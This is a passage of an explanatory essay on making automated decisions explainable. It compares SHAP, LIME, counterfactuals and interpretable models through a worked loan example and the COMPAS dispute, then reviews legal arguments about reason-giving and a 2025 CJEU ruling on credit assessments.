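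Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on these values. They showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must account for the whole score, an absent input must receive zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution must not fall. These conditions are sensible, but they do not determine which reference applicant to use. If the reference applicant had also missed one payment, A's missed payment would have received zero, even though A would have got the loan without it. Shapley values can identify the main factors, but a lender would still need counterfactuals to show what would have changed the decision.

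The exact calculation soon becomes too large. Three inputs have 8 combinations, while thirty have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee reduced the work by showing that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and weights each combination by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where *M* is the number of inputs and *|z′|* is how many of them have the applicant's values. The explainer can then sample combinations instead of trying them all. The result is an estimate, and it usually relies on the further assumption that the inputs vary independently of one another.

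### What firms use now

These methods are about a decade old and still common. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81 per cent of firms using AI had some method of explaining it, 72 per cent used feature importance (a general ranking of a model's inputs), and 64 per cent used Shapley values. More than half used three or more methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as the main post-hoc tools.

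Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP well above LIME. On a scale of 1 to 5, they give exact Shapley values 5 for including the inputs that matter and 5 for leaving out those that don't, while they give LIME 2 for each. For stability, they give exact Shapley values 4 and LIME 1. These scores are opinions rather than measurements. The researchers had ChatGPT propose the first set, then changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

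The 2024 figures may already describe a shrinking share of the systems in use. The most common type of model that year combined many small decision trees, which suits tables of data about applicants. By 2026 generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56 per cent of the systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that understanding how inputs led to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead.

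The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group of firms and regulators that the Bank convenes, describe a similar approach to generative AI, with adversarial testing, human oversight and auditable records of decisions. These measures may make a system safer without giving any one applicant a reason for a decision. Some researchers are trying to obtain such reasons by building explainers that read a language model's activations.

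### Testing a rule on applicant A

Suppose an explanation system produces this rule for A: approve if income minus debt is at least 30. For A the difference is 25, so the rule gives a refusal, as the lender's model does. The tester then tries ten nearby cases.

| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Model's score | Model's decision | Rule's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25 | 1 | 20 | Approve | Approve |
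| 45 | 25 | 1 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| 50 | 30 | 1 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 55 | 20 | 1 | 25 | Approve | Approve |
| 45 | 30 | 1 | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 | 25 | 1 | 25 | Approve | Approve |
| 45 | 20 | 1 | 15 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | Approve | Refuse |

The rule agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, but it omits the missed payment, without which A would have got the loan.

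Eight of the ten cases could not have exposed this because the applicants had exactly one missed payment. For them, the rule and the lender's formula give the same result, since subtracting 10 and requiring 20 is the same as requiring 30. The case with two missed payments could not expose it either, because the applicant would already have been refused with one, and a second only lowers the score. Only the last case could expose it, so a tester who left it out would have reported 100 per cent.

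A tester who varied missed payments more would have reported a much lower score. The ten cases contain nine different pairs of income and debt. Combining each pair with zero, one and two missed payments gives 27 cases, and the rule agrees with the model in 19 of them, or about 70 per cent. Whoever chooses the nearby cases therefore has a lot of control over the score. Reporting results for each input separately would help. The rule gets one of the two cases in the table that change A's missed payments wrong, which is much harder to overlook than one error in ten.

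Anchors, a later method from the researchers who developed LIME, would do better here. It looks for a short set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. For A, it could produce the rule "refuse if income is at most 50, debt is at least 25 and there is at least one missed payment". No one who meets these conditions can score above 15, so the rule is never wrong where it applies, and it includes all three factors. But it applies to only four of the ten nearby cases, and it doesn't show A how to get the loan.

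The remaining part of the system is the text that A receives. The lender might use the faulty rule to write that A's income exceeds A's debts by $25,000 and that the lender requires $30,000. A would probably find this clear and convincing. It is also good advice, because another $5,000 of income would get A the loan. But it gives A no reason to check whether the missed payment on file is a mistake.

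Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit ordinary customers better than a technical account, and cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A short list of changes that would each have altered the decision, including removing the missed payment, would stay well within that limit. Ribeiro and colleagues would also show the user an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. This estimate is useful for a regulator, but A could do little with a figure of 90 per cent without knowing which case had failed.

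### Who would run each part, and the cost

Several organisations could share the work, and the table gives a suggested division. The developer is the company that built the model, and the lender is its deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. One company may be both developer and deployer.

| Part | Who could run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each decision | Lender | Storage and protection of personal data |
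| Exact model version | Developer, with a fingerprint held by the regulator | Keeping old versions in working order |
| Right to query | Developer, under a contract or a legal duty | Computing time and some risk of copying |
| Realistic nearby cases | Specialist firm or regulator | Engineering and data about real applicants |
| Human terms | Regulator to list them, developer to train the system | Labelled examples |
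| Fitting method | Lender or specialist firm | Many queries for each explanation |
| Faithfulness test | Regulator or independent auditor | A fresh set of cases and more queries |
| Text for the applicant | Lender | Drafting and legal review |

Computing is unlikely to be the largest expense for a model like the lender's. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME, using 5,000 invented cases, took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees. At that speed, one laptop could explain 100,000 refusals in about three and a half days. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a Google network that labels images, took around ten minutes, so 100,000 of those explanations would have taken almost two years. Hardware has improved a lot since then, but an explanation that needs thousands of queries still takes thousands of times as much computing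 as the decision.

The staff probably cost more. Someone has to keep old versions running, label examples, negotiate access and check the text, and much of this costs the same for a lender with 1,000 applicants as for one with a million. Specialist firms could spread that cost over many customers, as long as developers let them query the models.

Regulators have started to build their own tools. In *Project Noor*, the BIS Innovation Hub is working with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA on a prototype that supervisors can use to examine banks' models independently. The hub listed the project as ongoing in August 2025. The project is not meant to set definitive standards, and banks would remain responsible for explaining their models. A supervisor with such a tool could choose the nearby cases itself, including the one with no missed payments.

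## The case for interpretable models in place of a separate explainer

The faulty rule for applicant A agreed with the lender's model in nine of ten nearby cases, but it failed on the one that would have revealed the missed payment to A. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, treats such errors as a reason not to use separate explainers for high-stakes decisions at all. She wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is a decision model whose whole rule a person can read and apply, so it needs no explainer.

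### Why a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong

If an explanation matched everything the model computes for every possible applicant, the lender could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell which. She argues that people who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the model either.

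Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, but in the data she has worked with, race correlates with both. An explainer could therefore predict such a model's outputs fairly well with the rule that people will be arrested because they are Black. The rule would have some behavioural faithfulness but no computational faithfulness, because the model never received anyone's race. She would call it a summary of the model's predictions, not an explanation.

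### The dispute over COMPAS

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and accused COMPAS of racial bias, which Northpointe denied. As part of its evidence, ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores without access to the formula. This model gave race a large weight even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than comparable white ones.

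In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) object that ProPublica's model assumed a straight-line effect of age. They estimate that the COMPAS score falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

A small example shows how this can produce a false effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 10 at age 20 and 4 from age 30 onwards. There are two Black defendants, aged 20 and 30, and three white defendants, aged 30, 40 and 50. The best-fitting straight line, with an extra term for race, adds 1.2 points for being Black. It predicts 6.4 for the Black 30-year-old and 5.2 for the white one, although both scored 4. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so ProPublica's model could have produced a false effect of race in the same way.

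Rudin and her colleagues reproduced ProPublica's result, then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder. Their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS need not depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history.

Their account is also an approximation from outside, though. They had none of the answers to the 22 questions that feed the parts of COMPAS about work, education and drug use, and they admit that only its designers could verify their conclusions. They also raise the possibility that it depends heavily on signs of poverty, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A score could ignore race and still disadvantage Black defendants in this way. ProPublica had also reported that COMPAS made different kinds of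 mistakes about Black and white defendants, and one can measure that without knowing the formula. (Rudin's group replies that a score using only age would look just as unfair on this measure.)

The dispute is weaker evidence against explanation systems than it first appears. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS, going by its documentation, would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. ProPublica had only a file of past scores, whereas an explanation system with the right to query COMPAS could change a defendant's answers one at a time and see how the score changed. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the mistake on his form but could not show that it had affected the score. He could have shown this with either the published formula or a single query using the corrected answer.

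Interpretable models have an advantage because they usually need fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, almost three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. The lender's three-input formula is nearly one already. People have traditionally made scorecards by hand, or by rounding the weights of a statistical model, but *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) shows that rounding can make the estimated risks unreliable. It presents a method, RiskSLIM, that searches directly for the best whole-number points. Rudin gives this example, which estimates a released prisoner's risk of arrest within three years:

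| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A longer record of prior arrests | +1 more |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total converts to a risk through

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-\text{score}}}$$

which gives 11.9 per cent for a score of −1, 50 per cent for 1 and 95.3 per cent for 4. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1 per cent. If one of those arrests belongs to someone else, he can work out for himself that his risk should be 50 per cent.

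A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user applies in order. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. The algorithm that found it, CORELS, looks for the list *f* that minimises

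$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f\text{ misclassifies case }i\bigr]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where *n* is the number of past cases and size is the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it removes at least one percentage point of error.

Additive models replace the fixed points with curves. For the lender, such a model would be

$$\text{score}=f_1(\text{income})+f_2(\text{debt})+f_3(\text{missed payments})$$

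and a person could read the effect of each input off a graph. The explainable boosting machine is a leading method for fitting these curves. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) notes that additive models may struggle when inputs interact. If the lender ignored missed payments for anyone earning at least $55,000, for example, no curve for missed payments alone could reproduce the rule, and the model would need an extra term for the two inputs together.

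Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree. An additive model with 300 inputs has 300 readable graphs, but hardly anyone could apply the whole model by hand.

### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful facts like age or income. She suggests that simple, accurate models often exist because many different models fit the same data almost equally well.

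Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application records, such as a later illness, so even the best model makes mistakes and many others make about as many. Inputs also overlap. People with large debts tend to miss more payments, so one model can give most of the weight to debt and another to missed payments. Researchers call the collection of nearly equal models a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime:

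$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{h\in\mathcal{H}:L(h)\le L(h^{*})+\epsilon\}$$

*H* is the family of models under consideration, *L* is a model's error rate, *h\** is the model with the lowest error, and *ε* is the extra error one will accept.

If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. Rudin offers this as a theory, and it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular task. Finding one can also take a lot of computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that the methods designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train.

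*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) used records of 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to look for simple models that predict reoffending. An audit had recommended replacing the prisons' risk tool with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The paper compared models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. For people released in 2019, the simple models known as scorecards reached 70.0 per cent, compared with 70.7 for CatBoost and 55.3 for the existing tool.

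They also collected 78 scorecards that were about equally accurate but gave very different points. On average, two scorecards gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent. For the rest, the prediction depended on which scorecard the prison chose. A prisoner in this group could see from his scorecard exactly why he was rated high risk, even though another scorecard, about equally accurate, would have rated him low risk. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest rating that any of the scorecards produces. Compared with using a single scorecard, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17 to 31 per cent.

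### Accuracy on tables of data

Additive models have done well in other comparisons too. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted defaults just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best alternative scored 0.844. The boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, compared with about 19 minutes for the alternative.

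*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares models on 40 datasets by how often they rank a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine averaged 0.919, and LightGBM, which also combines decision trees, averaged 0.917. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial, and on the other 24 the averages work out to about 0.908 and 0.909. The paper's own, more compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points below the top models across all 40.

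The simplest models sometimes do much worse. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), a weighted sum of the inputs scored 0.476 on a scale from 0 to 1, a decision tree scored 0.844, and XGBoost, another tree-combining method, scored 0.942. The evidence for equal accuracy is therefore stronger for additive models than for very short rules, although additive models may have more curves than a person can take in.

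Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though she had not encountered one in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. She suggests that the law could ban black boxes for certain decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Because the accuracy gap varies widely between datasets, the weaker rule seems the better first step. Companies that now charge for predictions from secret models would lose money if interpretable models replaced them, and Rudin suggests lump-sum payments for developers who release their models to the public.

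### Images and text

A single pixel has no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a table of loan applications. For images, Rudin points to a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The network does use these comparisons to classify the bird, but it still measures resemblance through many layers that nobody can read.

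Large language models (LLMs) are harder still to replace with interpretable models. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) writes, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He would have the LLM extract facts from documents and leave the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. Someone refused a benefit could then dispute a particular link. This remains a proposal, and he acknowledges that nobody has found a reliable way to translate ordinary language into the network's variables.

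Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a language model that has a readable stage built in. Their team at Guide Labs first used software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, including topics and tones of voice. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, to split its final activations into three parts before choosing a token. The score for a candidate token *y* is

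$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat{k}\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat{u}\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

*W_y* holds the output weights for that token. The vector *k̂* comes from the labelled concepts and *û* from others the model learned without labels, while *ε* is the remainder. Training penalises the model for detecting the wrong concepts, for leaving a large remainder and for repeating information across the labelled and unlabelled parts.

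The split shows exactly how much each concept added to a token's score, but this is computational faithfulness for the last step only. It does not show how the earlier layers detected a concept, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person can understand the whole model. By their measure, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the output scores, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. A label can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, which an auditor who read only the label would miss.

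Steerling-8B's developer reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In tests on smaller models, the loss in performance from the concept stage did not grow with scale. These are the developer's own results, and applying them to the largest language models is an extrapolation.

### Local explanations and unjustified rules

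Rudin's claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to a simplified copy of the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kortz ask only for an explanation that holds for one case and others close to it. The statement that the lender would have approved A at an income of $55,000 is exactly true, however complicated the model is. Anyone with the right to query the model can check the statement by running it once at that income.

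However, A cannot do that, and A's faulty rule gives the wrong result when the number of missed payments changes by just one. People who receive local explanations depend on someone else to test them, whereas anyone with a scorecard can calculate the score. Rudin adds that officials often have information that the model lacks, and a counterfactual does little to help them take it into account. For example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. With a scorecard, they could see at once that it was missing.

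A readable rule isn't necessarily justifiable, though. Rudin mentions a scorecard from 1928 that raised a prisoner's predicted risk of violating parole for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Her own rule list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with three prior offences. Anyone reading the list can see this, which makes the prediction easier to challenge. But nothing in the list would justify a court in treating the man as the greater risk because of his sex.

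## The case that legal reasons are more than influential factors

Under both the Harvard group's proposal and Rudin's rule list, an explanation can show which facts led to a decision without showing that those facts ought to count. Several legal scholars and philosophers think a more faithful explanation would not solve this problem.

### Causes and justifications

An examiner can run the model without A's missed payment to confirm that it was one cause of the refusal. A justification would be an argument that the lender ought to hold a missed payment against an applicant and count it as heavily as $10,000 of debt. Rerunning the model will never produce that argument, because each run shows only what the model does.

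Doshi-Velez and Kortz begin with a broader idea of explanation than the one they go on to use. They write that people generally take an explanation for a decision to mean "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome". In the next sentence they define an explanation as a description of how a decision-maker got from certain inputs to a conclusion, and they then require it to show how far an input influenced the output. This leaves out justifications, which is awkward because, according to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI aims to help people judge whether a decision is justified.

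The difference affects what A can dispute. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, a list of factors is all A needs. But if A did miss the payment, during a month in hospital, and wants to argue that it shouldn't count, A has to know what the lender thinks a missed payment shows. The hospital stay is a good answer if the lender takes a missed payment as a sign of carelessness with money, but it may make things worse if the lender takes it as a sign of low savings. The score falls by 10 points in both cases, so A can't tell from the list of factors which one applies.

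### Reasons as commitments

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A loan officer who tells A "we refused you because you missed a payment this year" implies that a missed payment is a ground for refusing other people too. On Schauer's account, the officer is now committed to deciding later cases the same way, unless a case differs in some way that matters, and then the officer has to say what the difference is. If another applicant with the same finances and the same missed payment gets a loan next week, A can fairly complain that the lender has abandoned the reason it gave.

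This also helps explain why officials sometimes prefer to give no reasons, since a reason given today can bind them in cases they have not foreseen. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away most of the appeals it receives without saying why.

An attribution records that the missed payment took 10 points off A's score under the present model, but it does not commit the lender to anything. The lender could, without breaking a promise, retrain the model next month, and the new version could give missed payments no weight. The Harvard group's design is even further from a commitment, because it gives each applicant a separate rule that only has to hold for similar cases. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, warn that people will still read such a rule as general. They will assume that what counted against one applicant counts in the same way against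 others who seem similar, which a complex model does not guarantee.

The group does ask why similar cases got different decisions. A model does well by that standard because it applies one formula to everyone until someone changes it, and most loan officers are less consistent. But a commitment restricts what the lender may do next, and no test of the present model can establish that the lender is restricted in this way.

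### Rules that people can read but not defend

Selbst and Barocas think the debate about explanation has treated two problems as one. A model is inscrutable when it is too complicated for a person to work through in their head, and nonintuitive when a person can follow the rule but cannot give a sensible reason why it should hold. They borrow an example of a nonintuitive rule from the law professor Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which style of shoe to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast.

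Credit scoring had rules like this long before machine learning. Selbst and Barocas cite a real system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points if they had been there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points for the next two years. Applicants had to stay for seven and a half years to get back to 39 points. An applicant two years into a tenancy could have gained 12 points by moving house. Selbst and Barocas use the example to show how complicated scoring can be, but it also fits their other category, because a clerk could apply this part of the system from a printed table but would probably struggle to defend it to an applicant.

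An explanation only describes a rule. People mostly use intuition to judge the rule, and Selbst and Barocas accept that this works in obvious cases. For example, the researchers who used LIME on the atheism model saw that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Intuition fails for strange patterns that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, and finding such patterns is often the reason for using machine learning.

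Some scholars would therefore allow only models whose inputs have an intuitive connection to the outcome. Lenders would then have to give up accurate patterns that nobody can yet explain, and keep some familiar ones that are false. Selbst and Barocas argue that insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help much either, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as odd as correlations. They suggest looking at how the developers built the model. Developers could document which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and what constraints they worked under, and a court or regulator could then ask whether they had taken proper care.

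*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) shows that a rule can predict who will repay without identifying what makes people default. A lender whose rule predicts well may therefore still need to explain why it works. Suppose that among the lender's past applicants, the people who defaulted were exactly those who had lost a job, and also exactly those who had missed a payment. A model that looked only at missed payments would have predicted every default, and an explanation that named the missed payment would have been perfectly faithful to the model. But job loss caused the defaults, and A, who missed a payment while in hospital, still has a job.

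Oh and Jin argue that making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful cannot close this gap. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happened, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes. That requires evidence from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment. Their paper is about scientific models, and they grant that someone who only wants predictions can do without such evidence. The argument therefore has little force against a lender that only has to show that its score predicts repayment, but it has more force against an official who claims to know why people default or reoffend.

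### What people need in order to object

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people who receive decisions have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put their interests and values to a decision-maker and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and she argues that institutions can protect it without an intolerable burden. They would owe people two kinds of rule-based explanation, a causal one of how the rules led to the result and a normative one of what is supposed to justify it.

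A counterfactual explanation gives A part of this. If A knows that an income of $55,000 would have been enough, A can ask for more hours at work. But A needs the normative part to argue that the lender should overlook a payment missed while A was in hospital.

Vredenburgh limits her argument to hierarchical institutions that people do not join by choice. A court or a benefits office clearly qualifies. A single bank is a harder case because A can apply to another, although that choice matters little if every bank buys its scores from the same company.

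In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide what such arguments require. She says that what would satisfy the moral motives behind a right to explanation is difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from these systems. She would instead judge them by their outcomes, which would protect applicants as a group but leave A with nothing to say to the lender about the hospital.

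Another objection is that none of this is specific to machines. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis" that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand, whether a person or a machine makes those choices. This supports the Harvard group's view that people and machines should meet a similar standard, but how much justification that standard includes depends on what the law already requires of human officials and firms.

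### A lender, a judge and an agency

A lender that refuses credit only has to give a list of factors. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender cannot merely say that the applicant's score was too low. But Selbst and Barocas point out that, under the official commentary, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A sample form offers 24 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". Most lenders keep to the form because the regulation protects those who use it properly.

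Even this modest duty can be hard to carry out sensibly. Winnie Taylor imagined a scoring system with eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. An extra point on any factor would have changed the result, so all eight are principal reasons. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulation, thought more than four reasons were unlikely to help an applicant, so the lender would have to pick four of the eight more or less at random. The applicant two years into her tenancy has a different problem. If the lender truthfully gave her "length of residence" as a reason, she would probably conclude that she should stay where she was.

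Selbst and Barocas also doubt that these notices do much to prevent discrimination, although that was one of Congress's aims. An applicant who sees only her own result cannot detect a pattern, let alone tell whether the lender has a good reason for a rule that produces it.

Sentencing falls somewhere in between. A ticked form was enough for the sentence reduction in *Chavez-Meza*, but even a full list of factors can leave out the most important part, which is why one consideration outweighed another. For example, a judge might give "the defendant's age" as a factor in sentencing a 19-year-old. Youth raises the predicted risk of another arrest, which may support a longer sentence, but many judges also consider young people less blameworthy, which supports a shorter one. Knowing that age added a year to the sentence would not show why the judge put public safety ahead of the defendant's immaturity.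 An appeals court reviewing an unusual sentence would want to know that reason.

*The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin judge had used a COMPAS risk score that rated the defendant at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because he could not assess the score's accuracy. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence but required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limitations. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding a significant problem. In her view, a judge who considers such a tool must put its strengths and limitations on the record as part of the ordinary duty to explain a sentence.

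A list of factors is least adequate when an agency is defending a policy. The Supreme Court requires a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a phrase Deeks quotes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In that case, an agency had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It explained that carmakers were planning to fit seatbelts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court objected that detachable seatbelts were no reason to give up on airbags, though it did not dispute that they had influenced the agency.

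*Judulang v. Holder* (2011) is an even better test, because the agency's rule was clear. The immigration appeals board had to decide which long-term residents facing deportation could ask for leniency. It compared each person's legal ground for deportation with the grounds for keeping people out of the country, and turned away anyone whose ground had no close match. An examiner could have answered all three of the Harvard group's questions about Joel Judulang's case. The Court still struck down the rule unanimously, because the comparison had nothing to do with whether a person was fit to stay.

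The standard for agencies is not especially high, though. Deeks reports that the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think an agency can generally meet it by showing that its algorithm works as intended and serves a justified objective. Courts defer to agencies particularly on technical predictions. Another scholar, Danielle Citron, worries that judges cannot review a decision properly if they cannot see the rules behind it. Deeks suggests that courts might defer less when an agency has bought an opaque model from a private company, because the expertise is not the agency's own.

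### Who could supply the justification

The Harvard group could fairly reply that it only set out to show that AI systems can meet existing duties, and that the existing duty for credit refusals is only to state the factors. This is a good answer for credit refusals, but it doesn't cover the agency cases or an employer that has to prove a test is necessary for the job.

The institution that adopted the model can supply much of what is missing. A human loan officer usually can't justify the lending manual either. He applies it, and the bank's head office defends it if anyone challenges it. A lender could divide the work in the same way. An explanation system would show how the rule applied to A, and the credit department would argue that the rule is proper, drawing on the documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend. The lender could also make the kind of commitment Schauer had in mind.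 It might promise to treat missed payments in a stated way for a year and, before switching to a new model, rerun old refusals to find any for which the stated reason no longer holds.

This works best when somebody chose the rule. The lender's formula has three inputs, and a person can defend each of them. If a model with 300 inputs has learned its own weights, the credit department may be able to defend most of them only by saying that they improve the predictions. A lender could probably justify a refusal on that basis, but a judge could not justify a criminal sentence that way, because the defendant must also deserve it.

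Deeks treats the judge as a consumer of explanations, without treating the model as a giver of reasons. The judge uses explanations to find errors and bias in a score, decides how much weight the score deserves, and then gives her own reasons for the sentence. The kind of explanation a court needs depends on the case. When an agency makes a general rule, a court may want to know about the model as a whole, including its training data and error rate. When the decision concerns one person, it may want an account of that decision. In a sentencing case, the judge may prefer the first kind and the defendant may need the second, and both might benefit from running counterfactuals.

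Deeks also hopes that an explanation will make judges less inclined to accept a machine's recommendation without question, but a clear, plausible explanation could just as easily make them more inclined to do so. Her proposal has the advantage of leaving the justification with someone who can be held to it, but it relies on judges asking for explanations. In 2019 she was puzzled that courts had not begun to insist on them in criminal cases. She thought the likely causes were the novelty of the tools, the developers' trade secrets and judges' lack of confidence with the technology.

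## What courts and regulators now require when a machine decides

In 2019 Deeks was puzzled that courts had not begun to insist on explanations of machine decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) required an explanation in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

### The phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

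The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to significant automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The court enforcing the ruling did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

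According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. According to the headnotes on Data Protection Hub, a full description of every step would not be enough either.

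If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's. The Court also held that national law may not automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

This right covers only automated decisions. If an employee of the operator had considered CK's application himself and refused it, this part of the GDPR would not have required him to explain his logic. EU law therefore sets a stricter standard for machines than for people here, whereas the Harvard group recommended a similar standard for both.

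### The procedure actually applied

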